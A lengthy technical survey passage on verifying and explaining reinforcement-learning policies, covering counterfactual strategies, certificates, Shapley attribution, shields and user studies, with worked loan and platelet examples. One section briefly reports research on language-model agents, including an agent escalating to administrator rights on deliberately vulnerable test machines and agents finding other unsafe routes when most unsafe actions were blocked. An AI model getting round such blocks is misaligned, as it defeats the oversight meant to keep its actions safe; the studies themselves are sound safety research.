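| Start | 0.1982 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Error | 1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Consultation | 1 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Application | 0.156 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Application+ | 0.0312 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Rework | 0.312 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Resubmit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Granted | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| Rejected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A checker can verify the upper bounds by averaging the next states' entries under the new policy and confirming, for each state, that the average does not exceed the state's own entry. For Application, the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.312 = 0.156. If all states pass, no true probability exceeds its entry, regardless of how the entries were found.

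The lower bounds need a stricter check: for every available action, the average must be at least as large as the entry. They also need the last column, which gives a number of steps within which the client could reach Rejected, whatever the client chooses. Without this column, the check could accept a false proof of impossibility. For example, if the client could wait at Rework forever, the entry of 0.2 would still pass the comparison of averages, even though a client who waits is never rejected. The check of the last column would then fail, because no finite number of steps would be correct for Rework.

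The first certificate uses 0.14 because rounding up from the closest policy would exceed the limit of 0.2. An analyst can avoid this by giving the solver a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.199, and then checking the result against 0.2 with exact fractions.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Standard interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding errors. With exact arithmetic or an improved version of interval iteration, they solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Certification usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out for models with more than ten million. The translation from a PRISM file to the MDP remains unverified, and the certificates do not prove that a counterfactual's change to the policy is the smallest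 possible.

### When the environment reacts

A counterfactual strategy changes the agent's behaviour but keeps the environment's probabilities fixed. Kobialka and colleagues leave environments that adapt to the agent's changes for future work, and they expect that modelling them will require stochastic games instead of MDPs.

The bank can ignore this problem if it gives its explanation to only one client. If it gives the same advice to all impatient clients, the share who resubmit at Rework rises from 30 to 86 per cent, and the bank receives almost three times as many reworked applications. If its budget allows it to grant only as many of these as before, their acceptance rate falls from 80 to 28 per cent. The advice, though valid for each client individually, then does not lower the average probability of rejection, which stays at 0.411.

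An interval MDP can cover a limited reaction by the bank. If the acceptance rate after rework cannot fall below 70 per cent, it is enough for clients to quit at Rework with probability at most 0.023. This works only if someone can justify the lower bound, and logs from before the change provide little evidence of how the bank will react.

### Requirements that nothing put to the test

A policy can satisfy a requirement without facing the situation the requirement covers. For example, the path that avoids the cell "act" never has to visit "reset". Similarly, a loan client who always takes advice first never makes a mistake in the form, and so satisfies "whenever there is a mistake in the form, ask for a consultation". The proof is correct, but the client might still quit if it did make a mistake.

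*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a September 2026 audit of agents trained with temporal logic, measures how often this happens with a vacuity score, the share of successful runs that would have satisfied the formula even if the required response had been impossible. The client who always takes advice first scores 1. A client who applies alone and consults after every mistake scores 0.95, since only one run in twenty contains a mistake.

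The audit compares this score with the lowest score a sufficiently successful policy can achieve. In the loan model, that minimum is also 0.95 for policies that always satisfy the rule. Most of the vacuity is therefore due to the environment, and the remaining 0.05 is due to choosing to take advice first.

In a version of the game Taxi, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required it to visit a maintenance point. They all satisfied the formula without showing that they would make the visit. In the "act" and "reset" example, a version of Frozen Lake, some trained policies took one kind of path and some the other, even though they had the same success rate and reward. When policies were rewarded only for satisfying the formula at the end, their vacuity score was on average 0.237 higher than that of comparable policies.

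The audit proves that weakening a clause, retraining the agent and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one, so both training runs can produce it. A difference between the results may then only reflect which of several equally good policies the learner happened to find. In 173 published specifications, only 631 of 4,526 parts of formulas passed an initial screening for this kind of test.

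The audit relies on exact calculations in small environments, and larger environments would require estimates. For a counterfactual strategy, an analyst can at least compute how likely the situation that triggers a clause is under the new policy. If that probability is 0, the explanation should not present the clause as something the agent has learned to do.

### From the model to the real system

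None of these methods can prove that the model matches the system. An analyst can test the match by running the changed policy in the real environment and comparing the outcomes with the predicted probability. If 20 of 100 clients who follow the advice are rejected, the result fits the predicted probability of 0.2, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.29. Such a test can expose a large error, but it cannot confirm that a policy predicted to just meet the limit actually does.

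For agents based on language models, there may be no finite model to start from. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes such an agent as an MDP in which each state is the whole interaction history and each action is a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token actions, more than any model checker can list.

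In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) therefore built a much coarser model. They recorded 20 runs of an agent on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, where it had to gain administrator rights. A language model sorted the commands and responses into categories, and the Alergia algorithm learned a Markov chain from the resulting sequences. For one computer, the chain showed that the agent often kept exploring after it had found what it needed.

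Every path leads to success in the part of this chain that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe, but this describes only the recorded runs. Even if all 20 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The chain also combines the agent's choices with the computer's responses, so it cannot be used to predict what a different choice would have achieved. Learning an MDP, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention as an extension, would separate the two. But a proof on that MDP would still depend on whether the categories keep every detail that affects what happens next.

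The requirement itself is another weak point. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of the formal planning descriptions that language models wrote from ordinary language had the right meaning. In another study, agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak because each claim rests on one or two studies.

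Advice from a learned model can still be useful if someone tests it on the real system. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned their chains into hints for a smaller language model, which succeeded in 3 of 60 runs without hints. With hints of a kind called "dynamic", it succeeded 17 times. The three other kinds each led to between 1 and 5 successes, which is little evidence of any effect.

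## Adding feature attribution

A counterfactual strategy identifies the decisions that have to change, but not what led to them. The calculation for the impatient loan client yields "quit less often at Rework" without using any information about why this client quits. Feature attribution adds this information by scoring each feature of an observation for its contribution to a decision.

The loan model has only one state called Rework, so it needs more detail before there is anything to attribute. Suppose the client's choice there depends on two features: whether the bank has kept them waiting for a long time, and whether documents are missing from the file. The impatient client faces both problems and quits with probability 0.7. The same client would behave differently in other circumstances:

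| Situation at Rework | Probability of quitting | Resulting probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Long wait and missing documents | 0.7 | 0.411 |
| Long wait only | 0.3 | 0.259 |
| Missing documents only | 0.1 | 0.183 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.183 |

### Shapley values

Together, the two features raise the probability of quitting from 0.1 to 0.7. It is not obvious how to divide this increase of 0.6 between them, because each one's effect depends on whether the other is present. A long wait adds 0.2 if the file is complete, but 0.6 if documents are missing.

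The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all orders in which one could add the features. There are only two orders here:

- Long wait: ½ · (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.4
- Missing documents: ½ · (0 + 0.4) = 0.2

For a set F of n features, let v(C) be the quantity of interest when only the features in the subset C are present. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)),

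where the sum runs over all subsets C that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

The formula comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority and none has one alone, so each gets a score of one third.

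In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the difference between having all the features and having none. In the loan example, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7 − 0.1.
- **Linearity.** If one combines two games in a weighted sum, the scores combine with the same weights.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that always contribute the same amount get the same score.
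- **Nullity.** A feature that never contributes anything gets 0.

### Why a score is not an effect

A feature's score can differ from the amount by which the probability of quitting would fall without that feature. The long wait has a score of 0.4, but the table shows that removing it would lower the probability of quitting by 0.6, to 0.1, which meets the limit of 0.2 on the probability of rejection. Subtracting the score instead would give 0.3 and wrongly suggest that the client would miss the limit. Completing the file would lower the probability of quitting by 0.4, twice the score for missing documents, but only to 0.3, which is above the limit.

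The scores differ from these effects in how they count the features' combined contribution. A long wait alone adds 0.2, and missing documents alone add nothing. The remaining 0.4 arises only when both are present. The Shapley value gives half of it to each feature, whereas removing either feature removes all of it.

The scores also don't determine how much quitting must fall. The required reduction of 0.5553 depends on the limit and the rest of the loan procedure, and would be the same even if the documents received all the credit. The counterfactual strategy of submitting 86 reworks in 100 would be the same whatever made the client quit, so it doesn't show the bank that shorter waiting times would help more than a clearer list of documents.

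### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In the loan example, a feature is "absent" when the wait is short or the file is complete. Many features can't be absent in this way. A robot, for example, always has some position. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), therefore defines v(C) by what happens when only the features in C are known.

To explain an action a in a state s, they average the policy's probability of a over all states that agree with s on the known features:

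v(C) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s′ agrees with s on C) · π(s′, a).

The weights P reflect how often the agent visits each state. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that use only the features in C, this average has the smallest expected squared difference from the original policy.

Suppose the four situations at Rework are equally common. With no information about the client, the probability of quitting is the overall average, 0.3. It is 0.5 if only the long wait is known, 0.4 if only the missing documents are known, and 0.7 if both are. This changes the scores from 0.4 to 0.25 for the wait and from 0.2 to 0.15 for the documents. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the earlier ones compare this client's situation with a trouble-free one, and the new ones compare it with the average. An analyst therefore has to report the baseline along with the scores.

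SVERL applies the same formula to three quantities:

| What one explains | What v(C) measures |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in C |
| Performance | The expected reward when the agent knows only the features in C in this state, and everything elsewhere |
| Value estimation | The expected reward that an observer would predict from the features in C, while the agent acts as usual |

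Beechey and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that follows road signs with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, but both roads are equally long. The sign makes the vehicle turn right, so its features get credit for behaviour but not for performance, because turning left would have been just as good. At the second junction, the sign also matters for performance, because a wrong turn would lead to a much worse result. For value estimation, the distance of 10 miles has a negative score at the first junction, since an observer can infer from it that the vehicle still has a long way to go.

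The difference between performance and value estimation also matters in the loan example. Suppose a client always submits the rework, and the bank refuses 30 per cent of reworked applications that had missing documents and 10 per cent of the others. If both kinds are equally common, missing documents score 0.1 for predicting a rejection, but 0 for behaviour and performance, because the client would have submitted the rework anyway. Presenting the 0.1 as a reason for the client's decision would therefore be a mistake.

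Many earlier studies of reinforcement learning used SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values, without analysing what the scores meant for an agent, which made the scores easy to misread. Some applied SHAP to the agent's estimated reward, so their scores explained its predictions. Beechey and colleagues use tic-tac-toe to show why such scores cannot be read as reasons for a move. In their example, the agent has to block its opponent's winning line. Both sides play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the predicted result is the same in every state. All nine squares therefore get a score of 0 for value estimation, although the scores for performance correctly single out the opponent's marks.

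Other studies applied SHAP to the number that identifies the chosen action. This works for quantities such as a steering angle, but not for a list of unrelated moves, because the average of move 1 and move 2 is not a move. SVERL avoids the problem by using the probability of each action. Another study also used probabilities but did not specify which states it averaged over, so its baseline is unclear.

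### Ordering platelets

Gross's study of platelet orders, also titled *COOL-MC*, combines attribution with verification. Platelets last only about five days, so a blood bank may run out if it orders too few and has to throw some away if it orders too many. The study models a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. The model's state consists of the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups, any pending order, and whether the next step is an order or the day's demand. Each unit stands for four real batches. The bank can store at most 30 units and choose among 31 order sizes, from 0 to 30, but it cannot order at weekends.

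Gross trained a neural network on this model with a penalty five times as high for a missing unit as for an expired one. The tool then built the Markov chain that the network induces, and Storm computed the probability of an empty store and of a full one within 200 steps, which is 100 days at two steps per day.

| | Trained network | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| States (for the empty-store property) | 5,209 | 1,684,220 |
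| Transitions | 41,987 | 20,369,593 |
| Probability of an empty store | 2.9% | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ at best |
| Probability of a full store | 1.05% | 0 at best |

The chain has less than half a per cent of the model's states, so verifying it takes little computation. The lowest possible risk of running out is about 90 million times smaller than the network's. Part of this gap arises because the network also had to limit waste, whereas a policy that only has to avoid an empty store can order generously and let platelets expire. The policy with the lowest combined penalty would be a fairer benchmark.

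A further query showed that in 1.5 per cent of runs the stock falls from at least five units straight to zero, having never been below five earlier in the run. About half of all stockouts therefore happen without a warning that staff could act on.

To find out which inputs the network relies on, Gross pruned one at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero, then rebuilt the chain and recomputed the probabilities. Pruning each of the two freshest age groups separately raised the probability of an empty store by 1,048 and 883 per cent, to roughly 33 and 29 per cent. Pruning either of the two oldest groups or the day of the week lowered it by up to 30 per cent. Pruning the oldest group had the largest effect on the probability of a full store, raising it by 37 per cent.

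Unlike a Shapley value, each of these figures is the exact effect of a specific change to the network on a verified probability. But setting the weights to zero makes the network act as if there were no fresh platelets, not as if their number were unknown. One might expect it to order more in response and run out less often, so the large increase is a reason to check the orders it actually places.

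Removing the pending order had no effect, and Gross suggests that the network can infer what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that, in the model, an order is pending only from the time the network places it until the next delivery, and the network makes no decisions in between.

Gross also used permutation to rank the features separately in each state. This method shuffles the values of one feature across the states, checks how often the network's choice changes, and labels each state with its most important feature. These labels can appear in temporal-logic formulas. For example, one can compute the probability of ever reaching a Friday on which the day of the week is not the most important feature. Such a state might be a concern because the bank cannot order again until Monday.

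The labels can be misleading, however. In some states, the pending order is labelled the most important feature, although removing this input changed nothing. Shuffling can insert a pending order where there never is one, or change the network's output in a state where only one action is available. In either case, the label has no bearing on the policy's behaviour. Gross also computed the average time to reach the first state with each label. The oldest age group is already the most important feature at the start, while the first state labelled with the middle group is reached after about 21 steps. A longer time means that a feature becomes decisive later, not that it matters more.

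**Action replacement.** Finally, Gross changed the policy itself. The network orders 14 units in 11.8 per cent of the reachable states. Replacing all these orders with orders of 6 barely changed the probability of an empty store (from 2.9 to 2.87 per cent) or a full one (from 1.05 to 1.03 per cent). Gross concludes that the network places the larger orders when there is enough stock to do without them. Another possible explanation is that the network rarely reaches these states. Their share of the reachable states does not show how often the network visits them, but Storm could compute the expected number of such orders.

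Action replacement is a counterfactual test with a proved result, but the user has to guess which action to replace. The method does not search for the smallest change that would bring the risk of a stockout below a chosen limit.

### Find the change, attribute it, verify again

Counterfactual strategies and attribution work best in a fixed order:

1. Compute the closest policy that meets the limit, or an approximation if the model is too large, and list the states in which its decisions differ from the original ones.
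2. In each of these states, compute behaviour scores for the action that has to become less likely.
3. Use the highest scores to propose a remedy, such as shortening the wait or retraining the network on similar states.
4. Add the remedy to the model, rebuild the chain and compute the probability again.

The first step keeps the analyst from explaining decisions that do not matter. For example, the analyst could explain why the loan client quits after a consultation, but this happens in only one run in a hundred. The last step is necessary because a feature's score does not measure the effect of changing that feature. In the loan example, it confirms shortening the wait, which lowers the probability of rejection to 0.183, and rules out completing the file, which leaves it at 0.259. It can also show what share of clients the remedy must reach. If the bank can shorten the wait for only some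 of these clients, it must do so for at least 93 per cent of them to lower their average probability of rejection to 0.2.

Shortening the wait changes the task but not the client's rule of behaviour, so this remedy is up to the bank. It also depends on the probabilities in the table being right. An analyst can test directly how a neural network acts after a short wait. For people, the probabilities have to be estimated from data, and clients who had a short wait may differ in other ways from those who had a long one.

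For the platelet network, the first step would have to use one of the less computationally demanding methods, because the model with 1.7 million states is far too large for the exact solver. The final check should cover the probabilities of running out of platelets and of filling the store, since a policy that reduces the first may increase the second.

### Sufficient and contrastive features

Shapley values measure each feature's average contribution. Another kind of attribution returns a set of features and a proof that the set is sufficient or contrastive. A set is sufficient if fixing the values of its features guarantees that the network makes the same decision, whatever values the other features take. A set is contrastive if changing only its features can change the decision.

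Suppose a network quits at Rework if the wait is long and documents are missing, or if another bank has made an offer. In the current case, all three conditions hold. The minimal sufficient sets are {offer} and {wait, documents}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {offer, wait} and {offer, documents}.

Each contrastive set contains at least one feature from every sufficient set, because changing the decision requires removing every sufficient reason for it. The minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient set, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. This duality makes it possible to compute one kind from the other.

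*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) extends these definitions from single decisions to runs of several steps. A sufficient set then lists features at each step that together force the network to repeat all its actions. Features can carry over from one step to the next. For example, if the destination never changes, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at all later ones, so the explanation needs to include it only once.

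A program called a verifier checks each candidate set by searching for an input that agrees with the set but leads to a different action. If there is none, the set is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues compared four ways of finding the smallest set. These are the results for 931 runs in a grid world, with up to 14 steps and eight features per step:

| Method | Average number of features | Average time in seconds | Runs solved |
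|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at once | 14 | 405 | 29.8% |
| Each step separately | 35 | 4 | 98.3% |
| Forwards, one step at a time | 7 | 1,396 | 17.9% |
| Contrastive sets, traced backwards | 7 | 39 | 99.7% |

The averages cover only the solved runs. Treating each step separately is fast but repeats information that carries over from one step to the next. The last method uses the duality by collecting contrastive sets and then computing the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. The contrastive sets are often small because neural networks tend to react to small changes. In one eight-step run, 5 of the 64 feature values were enough to force the whole path.

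These explanations have a stronger guarantee than any score. However, like counterfactual states, they do not cover the consequences of the network's choices. The networks were also tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons in the grid world and two layers of 32 for a simulated robot.

Bassan and colleagues also tested whether common attribution scores can identify sufficient sets. For each run, they took the features ranked highest by SHAP and by LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, selecting as many features as the smallest sufficient set contains. For single decisions, between 2 and 23 per cent of these selections were sufficient, depending on the method and the task. For two or more steps, at most 2.1 per cent were. The test is strict, since there may be only one sufficient set of the smallest size, and Shapley values are not designed to find it. But it shows that one should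 not present the top few features as the reason for a decision without checking that they are sufficient.

### Proofs against a specific alternative

Often only some alternative decisions are dangerous. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign causes more harm than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user name the alternative. Their method, ViTaX, then works as follows:

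1. Rank the input features by how strongly a small change in each affects the network's output for the alternative.
2. Take a number of features from the top of the ranking and let them all vary by up to ε.
3. Use a verifier to check that the output for the alternative always stays below the output for the original decision.
4. Find the largest number of features for which this holds by repeatedly halving the range.

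The result is an "even if" explanation: even if these features change by up to ε, the network will not prefer the 60 km/h sign. The search needs only about ten checks for an image with 784 pixels. The proof holds for any ranking, but a different ranking can produce a different set of features. In the main experiments, the proof covers only the named alternative, so the network might still switch to a third class.

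On a dataset of traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds per image and returned 31 features on average. VeriX, a verified method that covers all alternatives at once, took 1,536 seconds and returned 765. ViTaX also scored higher on fidelity, 0.78 against 0.10. However, fidelity here measures how far changes to the selected features push the network towards the named alternative, and ViTaX's ranking favours features with that effect.

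Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers and a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, but not policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their method should suit a network that chooses between a few actions. For example, one could check how far a robot's sensor readings can be off before it accelerates instead of braking.

### Scores for actions

Attribution can also apply to the actions in a recorded run rather than the features. In *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr start from an outcome such as "the agent is in a hole". For each action in the run, they compute the probability of this outcome k steps later if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy. They then subtract the average probability for the other actions available in that state. The difference is the action's score, which ranges from −1 to 1.

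In one run of the game Frozen Lake, an agent fell into a hole after five moves. The second move scored 0.315 and all the others had negative scores, so the second move was the critical mistake. On average, the other moves made a fall less likely than the alternatives would have.

Saulières and colleagues prove that computing the scores is hard in general, and they save time by following only the most probable transition in the last n steps. In Connect 4, this cut the average time from 21.5 seconds to as little as 0.33. The approximation gave the same most important action as the exact computation in 76 per cent of the Connect 4 runs and about 87 per cent of the runs in the two other tasks. No approximation is necessary if all the states fit into a list, as they do once a tool has built the induced chain, because the probabilities can then be computed in k rounds of simple arithmetic.

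Each score measures the effect of changing one action while the rest of the policy stays fixed. For example, take a loan client who always follows the impatient client's most frequent choice. For the outcome "rejected", quitting at Rework has a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which correctly marks it as a mistake. Applying without advice has a score of 0.525 − 1 = −0.475, so it looks like a good decision, but only because this client would quit after a consultation. Under the best policy, the client takes advice first.

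Shapley values can take such combinations into account if the changed decisions are treated as the players. Suppose the original impatient client switches to always taking advice first and always applying afterwards, which lowers the probability of rejection from 0.411 to 0.076. The first change alone raises the probability to 1, and the second alone lowers it to 0.402. The Shapley values for the reduction are −0.13 for taking advice and 0.47 for applying afterwards. Taking advice has a negative score even though both changes are necessary, so a client who dropped it because of its score would lose nearly all of the benefit.

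Counterfactual Shapley values also score features, but they explain the difference between two actions. Suppose a robot normally drives straight on with probability 0.8 and turns left or right with probability 0.1 each. When it sees an obstacle, it turns left or right with probability 0.5 each. If the obstacle is the only feature, its ordinary score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for "left" and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for "straight on". Its score for "left instead of straight on" is therefore 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2, so the obstacle explains why the robot turned. Its score for "left instead of right" is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so it does not explain why the robot chose left over right.

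By linearity, subtracting the ordinary scores always gives these scores, so they need no new theory. They add no information when there are only two actions. At Rework, for example, the scores for submitting are the scores for quitting with the opposite sign. Despite their name, they do not involve changing the policy or proving that the other action would have led to a better outcome.

### Objections to Shapley scores

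**A feature can get credit even if the policy ignores it.** Suppose a client quits with probability 0.7 after a long wait and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not documents are missing. If the wait is long exactly when documents are missing, and this happens in half of all cases, SVERL gives both features a score of 0.15, because each predicts quitting equally well.

The usual alternative is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones. The documents then get 0 and the wait gets 0.3. Beechey and colleagues accept this option but point out that it requires evaluating the policy in situations that never occur, such as a long wait with a complete file. A network's output there may be meaningless. A developer who wants to know which inputs a network uses may still prefer this method if the unusual combinations are at least possible.

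Neither method shows what the bank should do. If missing documents cause the long wait, a complete file would help even though the client never thinks about it. Beechey and colleagues mention versions of the Shapley value that include such causal relations, but have not yet worked them out for reinforcement learning.

**Plausible explanations of the scores can be wrong.** In the game Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that unopened squares with mines lowered the agent's expected reward. An obvious explanation is that seeing these squares unopened makes the agent more likely to open them. A separate set of behaviour scores supported this explanation, but the first set alone did not prove it. They also report that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the scores of two features in the game Taxi and still found an interpretation that seemed to fit, when they had looked at only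 some of the combinations over which the Shapley value averages. They say that scores are a source of hypotheses that need testing, and they call for user studies.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of features, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets and each subset requires an average over the states. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has 16 features, 65,536 subsets and about 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit for exact calculation. They outline a method for larger problems that samples orders and states, but they have not tested how well it works. Exact calculation is feasible for many models that are small enough to verify. The platelet model has eight features and therefore only 256 subsets, and the network's chain has about 5,000 states.

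**There is no simple way to summarise a whole policy.** Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores always average 0 over all the states that the agent visits, because they measure deviations from the agent's average behaviour, which cancel out. In the loan example with four equally common situations, the scores for the wait are 0.25 and 0.15 when it is long, and −0.25 and −0.15 when it is short. Averages over selected states, such as those where a counterfactual strategy changes the decision, can still be informative. Performance scores need not cancel out, but it is unclear what their average means. For ranking features across the whole policy, pruning and re-verification is easier to interpret, because it measures how much a stated probability changes.

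## Presenting the explanation and testing whether people can use it

A solver returns a counterfactual strategy as a table listing the probability of each action in every state. The loan client has a choice in only four states and can read such a table, but the largest Spotify models have about 15,000 states. Someone has to shorten a table that long, and the shorter version may describe a different policy from the one the solver checked.

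### Sentences and lists of changes

Kobialka and colleagues turn the table into sentences of the form "increase probability of action …" or "decrease probability of action …". In their bank example, the changes lower the probability of the undesired outcome from 0.64 to 0.09.

Such a sentence preserves the guarantee only if it also gives the state and the new probability. "Submit the rework more often" is the right direction for the impatient loan client, but a client who raises the submission rate from 30 to 50 per cent still faces a rejection probability of 0.335. "Quit at Rework at most 14 times in 100" is precise enough, because quitting less often than that only lowers the risk.

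Changes that depend on each other need more care. One example is the advice to ask for a consultation first and then apply, each in about 89 per cent of cases. A client who remembers only the first half raises their probability of rejection to about 0.94, so the explanation has to state that the two changes work only together.

A list of deviations, like the one that Lequen and colleagues produce, suits readers who already know the original policy. A complete list describes the new policy exactly. The list can safely omit states that the new policy never reaches, because decisions there cannot affect the outcome. If it omits any other state, the reader will follow the original policy there, so the shortened list needs its own check.

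For teams of agents, a list also has to show which tasks came first. Boggess and colleagues draw each run as a diagram in which an arrow from one task to another means the first had to come before the second. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown. They prove that the diagram agrees with every agent's sequence of tasks and omits no task. The proof covers one run, and another run of the same policies may produce a different diagram.

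### Decision trees that keep the important decisions

A decision tree replaces the table with a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, use such trees to explain how a system can reach an error. They keep the trees small by concentrating on important states. The importance of a state s under a strategy is

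P(the run visits s, given that it reaches the target).

For the loan client who quits at Rework with probability 0.1447, with Granted as the target, Rework has an importance of 0.325/0.8 = 0.41. Error and Consultation have an importance of 0 because this client never gets a loan after visiting either, so a summary can leave them out.

The method has four steps:

1. Compute a strategy that reaches the target with almost the highest possible probability. Where several actions are equally good, keep all of them.
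2. Simulate 10,000 runs that reach the target. Enter each state's decisions in the training data as many times as there are runs that visited the state.
3. Learn a tree that separates good actions from bad ones, and merge its smallest branches.
4. Compute the probability of reaching the target under the strategy that the tree describes. Merge as much as possible while this probability stays within 1 per cent of the optimum.

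| Model | States in the full strategy | Nodes in the tree | Loss compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor trading shares | 28,151 | 27 | 0.886% |
| Devices choosing network addresses | 60,463 | 7 | 0.106% |
| Two users sharing resources, 1.8 million states | 1,887 | 17 | 0.000% |
| The same with about 10¹³ states | 1,894 | 19 | 0.692% |

Brázdil and colleagues concluded from the seven-node tree that two devices can end up with the same address if the network detects the conflict too late. They used the tree for the shared resources to find a scheduler command that sometimes grants access wrongly. The violation happens only at a later step, so looking at the last action before the error would have missed the cause. They read these trees themselves and did not test them on other people.

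The merged tree is a new strategy, so the proof for the original strategy does not apply to it. The check in the fourth step provides a new proof, but if a counterfactual strategy only just meets its limit, a loss of 1 per cent can violate that limit. For example, if the probability of getting the loan falls from 0.8 to 0.792, the probability of rejection rises from 0.2 to 0.208. An analyst should therefore check the tree directly against the limit.

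These trees also mark each action only as good or bad and choose among the good ones with equal probability, so at Rework they can express "always submit" but not "submit 86 times in 100". Even if the tree meets the limit, the proof that the change is the smallest possible no longer applies, because merging branches can alter further decisions.

Without the final check, the tree may describe the policy poorly. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) converts policies into decision trees and has a language model write explanations from them. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the trees were 75 and 78 per cent accurate for the two behaviours tested. They got about a quarter of decisions wrong, so a proof about the policy does not extend to them.

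### Explaining why an action is too risky

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain a shield, a program that blocks an agent's actions when they are too risky. The risk of an action is the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Their explanation has three levels, and users can stop at the one they need:

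- The first tree sorts states into safe (all actions are below the permitted risk), critical (only some are), dangerous (none are) and unsafe (the violation has already happened).
- The second tree covers the group of states that contains the current one and gives the permitted actions.
- The third tree shows the most probable runs that lead from a blocked action to a violation. It adds runs until their total probability exceeds the permitted risk.

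In one example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the same speed takes the car to position 5, where braking can no longer prevent a collision.

For a three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. In the three-level version, the first tree has 57 nodes and the second has 45 on average. Some of this reduction comes from questions that users supply, such as how far away the nearest car is.

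The first tree classifies every state correctly. The third omits most runs but can still prove that the action is too risky, because the omitted runs could only add to the risk. The exception is when a run returns to the starting state, because the published definition then makes the agent repeat the blocked action, which can overstate the risk of taking it once. An agent that takes several permitted risks in a row can also exceed the threshold overall, because the shield assesses each action as if only the safest ones followed.

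With a threshold of 0.2, a shield for the loan client would permit both actions at the start and block quitting everywhere. The resulting rule, "never quit", is easy to remember, but it changes three of the client's decisions when changing one would be enough. The policy that is shortest to explain may therefore not be the one that changes the least.

### Wording by a language model

A language model can put any of these results into ordinary language. In *TalkToAgent*, one instance of GPT-4.1 picks the analysis that fits the user's question, and it picked correctly for about 97 per cent of 90 test questions. A second instance explains the resulting charts, and a third checks the code generated for alternative policies. The study assessed the explanations only through its authors' own reading of examples. For a verified result, it is safer to insert the states, actions and probabilities with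 a template and let the model write only the text around them.

### What user studies have measured

Kobialka et al. and Rieder et al. leave user studies to future work, so the evidence on whether people can use these explanations comes from studies of related kinds. Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's counterfactual states, and Boggess et al. tested their explanations of why a team of robots cannot carry out a requested plan. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested *ASQ-IT*, a system that finds video clips of an agent behaving in a way the user describes. Users choose the description from menus, and the system translates their choices into temporal logic.

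| | RACCER | Robot plans | ASQ-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121, in two groups | 88, each using both methods | 13 graduate students, in two groups |
| Compared with | GANterfactual-RL | A method adapted from single agents | Clips selected by an algorithm |
| Measured understanding | Predicting the agent's next action: 76.2% correct against 70.9% | Judging whether a new plan is feasible: 3.1 of 4 correct against 0.6 | Finding what triggers a fault: 1.88 of 3 points against 1.4 |
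| Better decisions | Choosing the agent that suits a given aim: 53.2% correct against 58.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Satisfaction | Higher for usefulness, detail and completeness, but not for trust, reliability or actionability | Higher on four of seven scales | Higher |

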